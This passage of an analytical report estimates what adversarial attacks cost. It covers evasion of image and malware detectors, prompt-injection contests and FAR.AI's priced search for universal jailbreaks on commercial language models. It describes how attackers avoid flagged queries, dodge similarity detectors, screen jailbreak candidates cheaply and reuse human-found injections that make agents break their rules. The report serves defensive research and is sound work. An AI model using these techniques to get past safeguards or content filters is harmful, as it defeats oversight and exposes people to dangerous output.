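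Newer attacks didn't always need fewer queries, since OPT needed twice as many as the older Boundary Attack. RayS needed few queries, but it can't find very small changes to a picture, and HopSkipJump outperforms it if the attacker can make enough queries. This limitation may not matter to a criminal, who needs the picture to serve its purpose but seldom needs the change to be invisible.

### When flagged queries cost more

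Since a flagged query can cost the attacker an account, a plain query count can be misleading. A better measure of the attacker's bill is

total cost = ordinary queries × price of an ordinary query + flagged queries × price of a flagged query

In the tests above, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. The attacks' designers had tried to minimise the total number of queries, so Debenedetti and colleagues looked for ways to replace flagged queries with ordinary ones.

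By testing midpoints, a program can find the classifier's boundary among 1,000 steps in about ten queries, of which about five land on the rejected side. The program can instead start on the accepted side and advance one step at a time until the classifier rejects an input. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to advance in large steps until the first rejection, go back one large step and continue in small ones. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

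Which method is cheapest depends on how much a flagged query costs relative to an ordinary one. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, the one-step method uses about 500 queries on average and the compromise about 32. The compromise is then cheaper than testing midpoints when a flagged query costs more than about eight times as much as an ordinary one. The one-step method is cheaper than testing midpoints when that ratio is above about 120, and cheaper than the compromise when it is above nearly 500.

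This helps only with measuring distances. When HopSkipJump tests a random direction near the boundary, the chance of rejection is about one half, and the program can't lower that chance unless it already has the boundary's location. HopSkipJump uses 93 per cent of its queries on such tests, whereas RayS uses 64 per cent of its queries to measure distances and so benefits more.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried the original RayS and their quieter version on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures from ImageNet. The original took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The quieter version took 311, of which 79 were flagged. If every query costs a tenth of a cent, the original is cheaper, at 23 cents against 31. If a flagged query costs $1 instead, the ranking reverses:

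original RayS: 53 × $0.001 + 172 × $1 = $172.05

quieter RayS: 232 × $0.001 + 79 × $1 = $79.23

The quieter attack is cheaper once a flagged query costs only about 1.9 times as much as an ordinary one. At $3 per flagged query, however, it would cost $237, more than the $200 for hand probing in the earlier invented example.

The penalties in this calculation are hypothetical, because every query to the commercial detector cost the same and there was no penalty for failures. The detector was much harder to evade than the research models. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because real services accept only ordinary image files, in which pixel values are whole numbers, so the program can't make the tiny adjustments that many attacks rely on. The altered pictures were visibly different from the originals, but their content was still recognisable. Earlier tests of similar attacks on commercial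 systems had used only three to five pictures because the queries were expensive.

To estimate realistic penalties, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at social networks' rules. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but its limits on harmless uploads were generous, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that a flagged query probably costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If an attacker had to replace an account after every seven violations, the original RayS would use up 25 accounts and the quieter version 12. These are guesses based on public policies, since the companies reveal little about enforcement.

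Avoiding flags can also add too many ordinary queries. With a cap on overall distance, the attacks that drew the fewest flags made at least 350 times as many queries in total as the original attacks. Salmani and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a site suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. If the site also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit, the million ordinary queries require about 400 accounts. The attacker could make them all from a single account, but that would take more than a year.

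Salmani and colleagues therefore designed a search that accounts for both prices. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the program advances by 1/(c + 1) of the remaining distance instead of half. This is the same as testing midpoints when c is 1, and it becomes the one-step method when c is very high. When c is 1,000, testing midpoints costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. They also reduced the cost of testing random directions by moving the test points slightly into the accepted region and giving the rarer rejections more weight.

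They measured the benefit by giving each attack a fixed budget and checking how close its altered image came to the original. When a flagged query used twice as much of the budget as an ordinary one, the changes hardly mattered, reducing HopSkipJump's median distance from 2.24 to 2.13. When it used 1,000 times as much, they reduced the distance from 23.7 to 12.3. The method assumes that the attacker knows this ratio, which a real attacker would have to learn by losing accounts.

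### Detecting repeated similar queries

Both kinds of search send many slightly different versions of the same picture. A provider can look for this pattern even if it flags no individual query. It stores recent queries, usually as short fingerprints rather than full images, and compares each new query with them. *Blacklight*, for example, detects attacks by counting how much of a new fingerprint matches an earlier one. Most customers have no reason to upload hundreds of nearly identical photographs, although someone who edits pictures or uploads video frames might trigger a false alarm.

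In the cost formula, this defence raises the price of ordinary queries. It especially hinders an attacker who tries to avoid flags, because the one-step method may send hundreds of pictures, each only slightly different from the last. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stealth does not account for such defences. A provider that punishes flagged queries and also looks for similar ones makes it harder for an attacker to save on either flagged or ordinary queries.

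Attackers who know about the check can make their queries less alike, but the answers then give less precise information about the boundary. They can also divide the queries among several accounts, which costs more and fails if the provider compares queries across accounts. A defence that stops an unmodified attack may do much worse against one designed to evade it, so a fair test has to include both. The adapted attack's cost matters as well as its success rate, since a defence that makes each success ten times as expensive may still be worthwhile.

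### Practising on a substitute model

An attacker can avoid all these penalties by developing the attack on a substitute model and transferring it to the target, which may need no test queries. The substitute has to resemble the target, however, and if the attacker trains it on the target's answers, some of the training queries will be flagged.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, studied what happens when an attacker's substitute model poorly resembles the target. They had tried to test the models of large technology companies but didn't know what data to train a substitute on. In the experiment, the attacker and the defender each trained a model for the same simple task, such as telling cats from dogs. The two models could differ in the source of their training pictures (Bing or Google), in their design, and in the proportion of training pictures from each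 class.

Across about 13,000 tests, attacks lost strength when the substitute model differed from the target in any of these ways. Even building a separate dataset for the same task could make an attack less effective. Real attackers don't know how far their substitute differs from the target, so they can't tell in advance which of these differences they will face. Alecci and colleagues also found that simple ways of obscuring an image worked well as attacks. These methods also need no substitute model and little expertise, which helps explain why someone might prefer them to a search algorithm.

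### A production malware detector

Transfer is much easier if the defender has published the model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had publicly released Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so an attacker could search for a working change in private without first copying the model through queries.

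The researchers measured the attack's difficulty by how many bytes of a file they had to change. They first tested 1,130 files of 113 types without requiring the files to keep working, and changing five bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time. They then tested seven common file formats, allowing only changes that kept the files working. Changing thirteen bytes was enough for a 90 per cent success rate, and with more changes they succeeded every time.

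These rates apply to Magika alone, not to Gmail as a whole. To test the complete system, the researchers sent one malicious file to their own account, with Gmail's permission. It arrived, which required getting past several other checks as well as Magika. This single test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have succeeded.

They then looked for a defence with engineers at Google. Keeping the production model secret and publishing a separately trained version helped somewhat. An attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35 per cent of the time when changing ten bytes, compared with about 90 per cent against the published model. But an attacker could regain much of that success by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Altering which parts of a file the model reads didn't prevent this. An attacker with many substitutes, up to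 4,096 in the experiment, could succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

Training the model on examples of the attack lowered its accuracy on normal files from 99 to 97 per cent when the training covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90 per cent when it covered changes of 15. Gmail handles so many files that even a small loss of accuracy affects many users.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles each file's data with a secret key before the model reads it. Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew the method but not the key and had trained 512 substitute models. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file. The defence doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key, and the researchers say that an attacker could still defeat it by querying the real system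 directly many times.

Before the change, the attacker's fixed cost was little more than a free download and the skill to write the search. Afterwards, training hundreds of models brought only a modest success rate. The study doesn't estimate either cost in dollars, and the researchers admit that bytes are an imperfect substitute. Unlike a photograph, a malicious file doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, so an attacker may not care whether the attack takes 13 bytes or 1,000.

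Nasr and colleagues present the case as an exception to the rule that real attackers have easier options than research algorithms. Fooling Magika was probably less work than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. But the study doesn't report that any criminal had used the method, even though the model was publicly available.

### Paying per query for commercial models

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) reports prices for attacks on three commercial multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The researchers altered 100 pictures to make a model describe something else, such as a dog instead of a panda. In one version of the attack, they sent the target 121 queries per picture to find out which parts of the image most affected its output. In the other, they sent these queries to a free model on their own computer and didn't query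 the target until the final test. Both versions used other freely available models to calculate the changes to the pictures.

| Model | Success without target queries | Success with 121 target queries | Query fees per picture | Query fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | $0.154 | $0.16 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% | $0.207 | $0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | $0.213 | $0.30 |

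The last column divides the fee by the success rate. These amounts are tiny, but the queries added few successes. On GPT-5, querying the target for 100 pictures cost about $15 and produced four more successes, or nearly $4 for each extra one. Each extra success cost about $5 on Gemini and $3.50 on Claude. With only 100 pictures, differences of four to six successes could be partly due to chance.

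Using fewer queries was more economical. With 61 queries per picture, the success rate on Claude was 59 per cent, or about 18 cents per success. Tripling the standard number of queries to 361 raised the success rate only from 70 to 71 per cent. An attacker who can try another picture after a failure has little reason to pay for the highest success rate.

The query fees don't include the cost of computing. The version without target queries took about 15 hours of graphics processor time for 100 pictures. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is 30 cents per picture, more than the query fees for any of the three models. The fees also leave out the time spent inventing the method, though anyone who copies it avoids that work.

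A more sophisticated attack wasn't always worth the extra computing. M-Attack, an older and simpler method that also makes no queries to the target, succeeded on 96 per cent of pictures with GPT-5 and 81 per cent with Gemini. It took about one minute of computing per picture, compared with six for the new method. The difference in success rates was large only on Claude, where M-Attack succeeded on 9 per cent of pictures and the new method on 64 per cent. An attacker who could choose among the three models could use the simpler attack and avoid Claude.

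The success rates also depend on the definition of success. A language model compared the target's description of the altered picture with its description of the intended scene, and the attack counted as a success if the similarity was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human judges agreed with the model's verdict in 93.7 per cent of the 300 cases they checked. But when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required the description to match all three keywords for the intended scene, the version with target queries succeeded on only 22 per cent of pictures with GPT-5, 17 per cent with Gemini and 13 per cent with Claude. By that standard, the query fees per success rise to between $0.70 and $1.64.

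In the main test, each pixel value could change by up to 16 of 255 levels. Halving this limit also cut the success rate, from 97 to 82 per cent on GPT-5 and from 70 to 5 per cent on Claude. Some simple defences helped too. In a separate test on 50 pictures, averaging neighbouring pixels before the image reached GPT-5 lowered the success rate from 94 to 56 per cent. The attack didn't need special access, as 92 per cent of 100 altered pictures worked when the researchers uploaded them through the companies' ordinary websites.

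These prices show that query fees can be a minor expense when the provider doesn't penalise the queries. However, making a chatbot misdescribe a picture isn't worth much by itself. The prices aren't comparable with the price of a jailbreak, because the study didn't test whether the altered pictures could get past a content filter or the safeguards against harmful requests.

### What security researchers chose to measure

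Studies that report prices or attack complete systems are uncommon. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 per cent experimented on real systems, and 27 per cent never mentioned economics. Sixty-three per cent used images as test data, while 5 per cent used malware, phishing or network intrusion data, although criminals have most reason to evade detectors in those areas.

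Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the individual papers wrong, but the literature as a whole gives much more evidence on whether an attack can work than on whether anyone would pay for it. The review stops in 2021, so it can't show how much researchers have changed their habits since.

Some of the papers that attacked real systems found that standard search methods weren't enough. One team attacking commercial speech recognition reported that it couldn't directly use any existing gradient-estimation method, so it relied on its knowledge of audio. Another team sent no queries to its target and worked from educated guesses about what makes speech sound natural. Both teams were skilled and had good reasons to use an algorithm, but part of their method was closer to expert probing by hand than to automated search.

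In 57 per cent of the papers, researchers tried to measure the resources needed for an attack or defence, but they often left out human time and expertise. In a phishing-evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team made 320 queries over 42 days. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries but probably needed much less human effort.

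## Contests in which people and programs attacked the same targets

Few laboratory studies compare their programs with a person probing by hand. Contests allow a more direct comparison because everyone gets the same targets and each entrant decides whether to work by hand or write a program. The results conflict. In the largest study of the question, people who used automation succeeded more often, but in a later contest the entrants together beat a strong search program.

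### The 2021 phishing contest

The contest that a team won with only 320 queries was part of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. CUJO AI, which supplied the detectors, describes the rules in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and tried to get each one past seven detectors without changing how it looked in a browser. Each detector reported the probability that a page was phishing, and the page passed if that probability was below 0.1. Each pass earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to the entrant with fewer queries.

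Four of the nine entrants scored 70. The dates in the table come from Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the organisers' logs.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 |

The winners, two data scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as Ryan Reeves, who came third, but they probably did more work. They finished on the last day, while Reeves worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners therefore spent up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for Reeves, or seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight).

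These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours. By Kaspersky's own account, the pair saw a leading score of 343 queries soon after entering. That score appeared only on day 41, so they may have worked for much less than 42 days. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the pair started so late, because the pair had made a submission on day 31.

If every query cost $1, perhaps in lost accounts, the winners would have saved $288 compared with Reeves. That would be only $4 a day if using fewer queries took 72 extra person-days, but it would be worthwhile if it took one or two. At a tenth of a cent per query, the saving would be 29 cents, which is hardly worth any effort.

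Suppose that Reeves's 12 days were worth $200 each and that the fourth-placed team, which probably automated its queries, spent no labour. The team's attack would then be cheaper than his if each query cost less than about 26 cents.

Sending many queries didn't guarantee success. The last-place entrant sent 110,222 queries, more than 2,600 a day, and scored three points. CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked.

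The rules also influenced the entrants' methods. The Kaspersky pair considered using many queries to copy the detectors, but dropped this plan because they had to beat the leader's low query count. They relied instead on what they knew about phishing and, in their words, "pure chance". Without the public leaderboard, they might have chosen the automated method. Reeves combined expertise with something close to non-adaptive search, working through a public list of ready-made inputs until one passed every detector.

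The next year, the organisers removed the limits on queries and stopped counting them in the results. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests in the phishing track and 891,640 in a new face recognition track. The winner of the face recognition track had used the most queries, but the winner of the phishing track had not. This is consistent with search working better on images than on web pages, but there is only one result for each.

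Simple methods also did well against malware detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how the winning attackers in the 2020 competition used a simple, known technique to get all 50 of their malicious files past every detector, including one that had stopped 77 per cent of the files submitted against it. In 2021, Kaspersky's malware team began with a gradient method, which uses a substitute model to calculate changes to a file, but five of the six detectors still caught the altered files. The team then studied the detectors and designed changes that would have earned second place if all the files had still worked. Some failed the contest's test of their behaviour, and the team came sixth.

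### The Crucible study

Crucible is a website where the security company Dreadnode hosts hacking challenges, many of which involve getting a language model to reveal a secret. Users can type into a chat window or connect a program, for which the site provides sample code. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. They reported a success rate of 69.5 per cent with automation and 47.6 per cent without it.

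Success rates here count each pair of user and challenge once, so someone who tried four challenges counts four times. A pair is a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9 per cent of their challenges, and those who combined it with hand probing solved 63.1 per cent. Only 2 per cent of individual attempts succeeded.

| | With automation | By hand |
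|---|---|---|
| Pairs of user and challenge | 347 | about 6,280 |
| Share solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Average attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| Attempts per solved challenge | about 680 | about 17 |
| Reported median time to solve | 11.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

The paper's figure of 5.2 per cent is the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation, 347 out of 6,627, where the total is the sum of the numbers of users on each challenge. The abstract wrongly calls it a share of users, and the introduction wrongly calls it a share of attacks. The share of attacks that were automated was far higher.

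Mulla and colleagues also describe the averages of 472.5 and 8.0 attempts as per session, meaning an unbroken run of activity. But they counted 868 automated sessions, which at 472.5 attempts each would make about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. Treating the averages as per pair gives about 214,200 attempts, almost exactly that total, with automation accounting for roughly three-quarters of them.

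On this reading, users made about 40 times as many attempts per solved challenge with automation as by hand. Attempts on Crucible were free, but at $1 each, a solved challenge would have cost an average of $680 with automation and $17 by hand. A few extreme cases affect these averages. One user made 37,698 attempts, and one challenge drew 55,201 attempts from 311 people, only 14 of whom solved it.

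The solving times are less reliable. The paper reports that successful hand probing was 5.2 times as fast, but dividing 11.6 by 1.5 gives 7.7. It also gives a median of 22 minutes for all successful users, which is higher than the median for either group and can't be right if all three figures describe the same solves. For one challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

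Even correct times would be hard to interpret, because the clock ran from the first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks. On one challenge, the median manual solve took 3.9 minutes but the average was 321 hours, presumably because some people came back weeks later. Any time spent writing a program before the first attempt wasn't counted.

Another problem with the difference in success rates is that people chose whether to automate. Someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program. Mulla and colleagues therefore expect automation to be more common on hard challenges. On the two challenges that nobody solved by hand, 48 and 85 per cent of users automated, compared with 1 per cent on one of the easiest.

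Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the overall gap in success rates, though. If the people who automated had succeeded only as often as hand probers did on the same challenges, they would have solved about 48 per cent, based on the figures for each challenge. That is almost the same as the actual manual rate, so the challenges that people automated were, on average, about as hard as the rest.

Persistence is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap between manual and automated success rates. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41 per cent never solved anything. Someone who tries five messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, while someone who writes a program has already decided to make an effort and probably has more technical skill. The manual and automated labels add to this bias because they depended partly on the number of requests in a session.

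To measure what automation contributes, researchers would have to assign people at random to manual or automated attacks, or at least compare the methods after equal effort. The Crucible data show, however, that a program can continue when most people would stop. In one automated session, the user succeeded on the 614th attempt.

### People and a search program against the same defences

More recent contests have focused on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as those for sending emails or editing files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's.

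In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

One of their methods was an adaptive search in which a language model proposed new attack texts based on the results of earlier ones. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, so the search could measure progress even when every attempt had failed. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with an attack text that didn't change in response to the target. PIGuard is a filter that screens what the agent reads.

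| Target | Success with fixed text | Success with adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. If every successful run against GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard took 82 queries and every failed run used all 800, the attacker would need an average of about 915 queries per success. The search rarely made progress after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker who gave up at 200 might need only about 290.

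The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote attack texts on a web page and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Twenty-nine combinations of task, model and defence appeared both in the contest and in the tests of the search program. Entrants collectively succeeded on all 29, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent.

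The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario and only one of them had to succeed, whereas the program had one run. If each run had a 69 per cent chance of success on every scenario and the runs were independent, at least one of two runs would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and at least one of three 97 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others and a program that fails once on a hard one will often fail again.

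Individuals' results were much closer to the program's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. People put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest suggests that a search program can match a determined individual, but not that it can replace a crowd with different ideas. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks.

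Success rates in this contest also depended heavily on who was trying. Entrants attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with 28.8 per cent of submissions when it had no defence, and with 43.7 per cent when it had a defence called Spotlighting. The defence probably did not make the model easier to attack. More skilled or better practised entrants may have made more of the submissions against the defended version.

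The contest took place in 2025, and attack programs have continued to develop since then. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes automated attacks that use self-play, in which a system trains by competing against itself. The 69 per cent figure describes one program with one budget and may understate what current programs can do.

### The price of human attempts

Contest results seldom show what human work costs, because most entrants receive nothing. One recent exception is *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, for which researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company. They worked 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model.

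The company's rate works out to about $139 an hour, or $52 per successful strategy. The experts tried about 20 strategies an hour, and roughly one in seven or eight worked. A criminal might work for less, but would also have to learn the skills that the company's rate pays for.

Public competitions obtain successful attacks for much less money. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one of the largest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, and the prizes totaled $171,800.

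*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which the agent's final answer usually also had to hide the attack from the user. The competition had 464 entrants and $40,000 in prizes.

| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
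| Attempts per success | about 29 | about 31 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |

The prize money is what the organisers paid, not what the attacks cost. Most of the labour was unpaid, because entrants spent time on attempts that earned nothing. The definitions of success also differ, so the gap between $5 and the experts' $52 doesn't measure how much cheaper a crowd is.

Neither competition separated human from automated attempts, so the results can't show which method worked better. Entrants averaged about 900 attempts in the first and 585 in the second, which is possible by hand, but some may have used scripts. The target made a large difference in the later competition, where entrants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

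### Reusing what people find

Programs can reuse attacks that people found by hand. After the 2025 competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. Most of the models broke their rules within 10 to 100 queries in nearly every scenario. This replay was a non-adaptive search, and it needed no search algorithm because people had already devised the attacks.

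Dziemian and colleagues did the same with 2,679 attacks from the later competition. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A success against Opus took about 17 times as many attempts as one against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it might still be more useful to an attacker who wanted to target many models.

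Some attacks also worked on different tasks with little change. One group of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 texts came from one person, and three of the next four most reusable groups also each had a single author. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern in another contest, where many of the 1,433 winning attacks used the same approach in different settings.

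This changes an attacker's choice between hand probing and automation, because a skilled person can find a reusable attack once, at a fixed cost, and a simple program can then apply it at a low marginal cost. Most of the fixed cost of automation may therefore be the cost of obtaining an attack idea from someone else. Reuse isn't free, though, since attacks that had worked once didn't always work again, even on the same model.

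### Incentives in contests and in crime

CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, helped to analyse the later competition. It argues that contests are a better way to measure how defences will hold up against real adversaries. This is reasonable for testing whether a clever person can get past a defence. Contests are a less convincing guide to what criminals will do, because entrants have permission to attack and don't risk arrest.

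Contestants also lose nothing when an attempt fails, which gives automated search an advantage it may not have elsewhere. In the later competition, there were about 30 failures for each success overall, and about 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. If each failure cost an attacker $1 in lost accounts, a success would cost about $30 on average and $200 on Opus, not counting labour. An attacker working by hand might then do better than automated search if their method got fewer queries flagged.

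The rewards also differ, because entrants compete for prizes and reputation, and organisers often pay for things that have little value to a criminal. In the contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held, the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200, so entrants kept shortening attacks that already worked. A scammer with a working text would be more likely to use it as often as possible. The 2025 competition rewarded the number of successes, but its entrants still didn't have to find victims or turn access into money.

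Entrants usually get more information too. Those in the later competition could read the conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say that a real attacker would have to find this out separately, so they treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks made in a single step. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, and a three-week bug bounty now covers deployed agent systems, which should make the conditions more realistic.

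A contest also lacks a defender who wants to stop the attacks. The organisers of the later competition were collecting attacks, so they had no reason to block one that worked. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of ideas. A company that saw 63 nearly identical texts succeed against its agent could block them all at once.

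## Priced tests of the safeguards on commercial language models

Contest prizes are a poor guide to an attacker's costs. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tried to estimate those costs directly for four leading commercial models. They searched for universal jailbreaks and divided the fees they paid by the number they found. Each universal jailbreak cost about $58 on the weakest model, and they found none on the two strongest.

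### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested every model on the same sample of 1,500. A program chose 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced attacker composed the other 500 from building blocks that tend to work.

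Both samples count as non-adaptive search. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive search because it would have cost too much at this scale. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, reports that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they tested candidate jailbreaks in three stages. A candidate first had to work on half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72. A candidate that passed the last stage in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

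| Model | Developer | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Average price, random search | Found with expert guidance (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | more than $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | more than $14,000 | 0 |

Multiplying the average price per success by the number of successes gives a total of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per random candidate. The price per success differs mainly because candidates succeeded 3.5 times as often on Grok. Gemini's price per success is uncertain because it is based on only 18 successes. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly $180 to $440, compared with $46 to $74 for Grok.

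FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what an attacker can get for $58. It describes an attack on Grok that obtained harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the full results, however, no candidate attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, and the candidates from random search tended to work in only one domain.

Newer models aren't always better protected. The expert-guided sample contained ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 withstood every candidate, as did the newest Claude and GPT models, which Timm and colleagues tested two weeks later.

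The team also tested one of the simplest forms of probing by sending every request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the other 180 requests, whose harmful purpose was more explicit. Someone who needs only one answer may therefore occasionally get it by paying for ten queries.

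### The cost formula

The average price isn't quite what an attacker wants to know. An attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, and many of the 63 on Grok could be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, the expected cost of finding the first one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

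The price per attempt is the fee for one request and its answer, so it depends on the model's prices and the length of both.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests them. In the formula, the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors get a longer test of 103 attempts, including the first eight. That is enough to give a candidate that works 85 per cent of the time an 80 per cent chance of passing, while one that works only 75 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance. If a share s of candidates survives the screen, then

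attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

When one candidate in ten passes the screen, the average is 17.5 attempts instead of 103. The screen rejects few good candidates. A candidate that works 80 per cent of the time passes 99 times in 100, while one that works 30 per cent of the time passes about 19 times in 100.

For the third factor, Timm and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests and add up these chances, so a borderline candidate counts as a fraction of a success. If the chances for 1,000 candidates add up to 50, the attacker needs 20 candidates per success on average.

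The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful candidates resemble one another. The overlap between two candidates is the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every candidate contains. For ten equally good candidates, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if every pair overlaps by half, and 10 if all are identical.

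With an invented fee of 5 cents per attempt and a redundancy factor of 1.5, the formula gives

$0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 1.5 = $26.25

Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per candidate and pay $154.50. The next table shows Timm and colleagues' estimates for the two weaker models.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
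|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Screening makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper without requiring better ideas for attacks, so knowing some statistics gives an attacker a real advantage.

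The redundancy factor is harder to justify as a cost. Someone who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool finds the first success just as quickly, on average, whether or not the successes are alike. Similarity matters more afterwards, because one fix by the developer may remove all the similar successes. The factor therefore seems better suited to measuring how long an attacker's supply of successful attacks would last.

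The price depends heavily on how it is measured. For cyber requests on Grok, the launch announcement gives an average of $24, while the formula gives $206. Gemini's median price across the domains also ranged from $285 to $3,300, depending on the size of the screen. Grok was cheaper than Gemini at every setting, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

### When the search finds nothing

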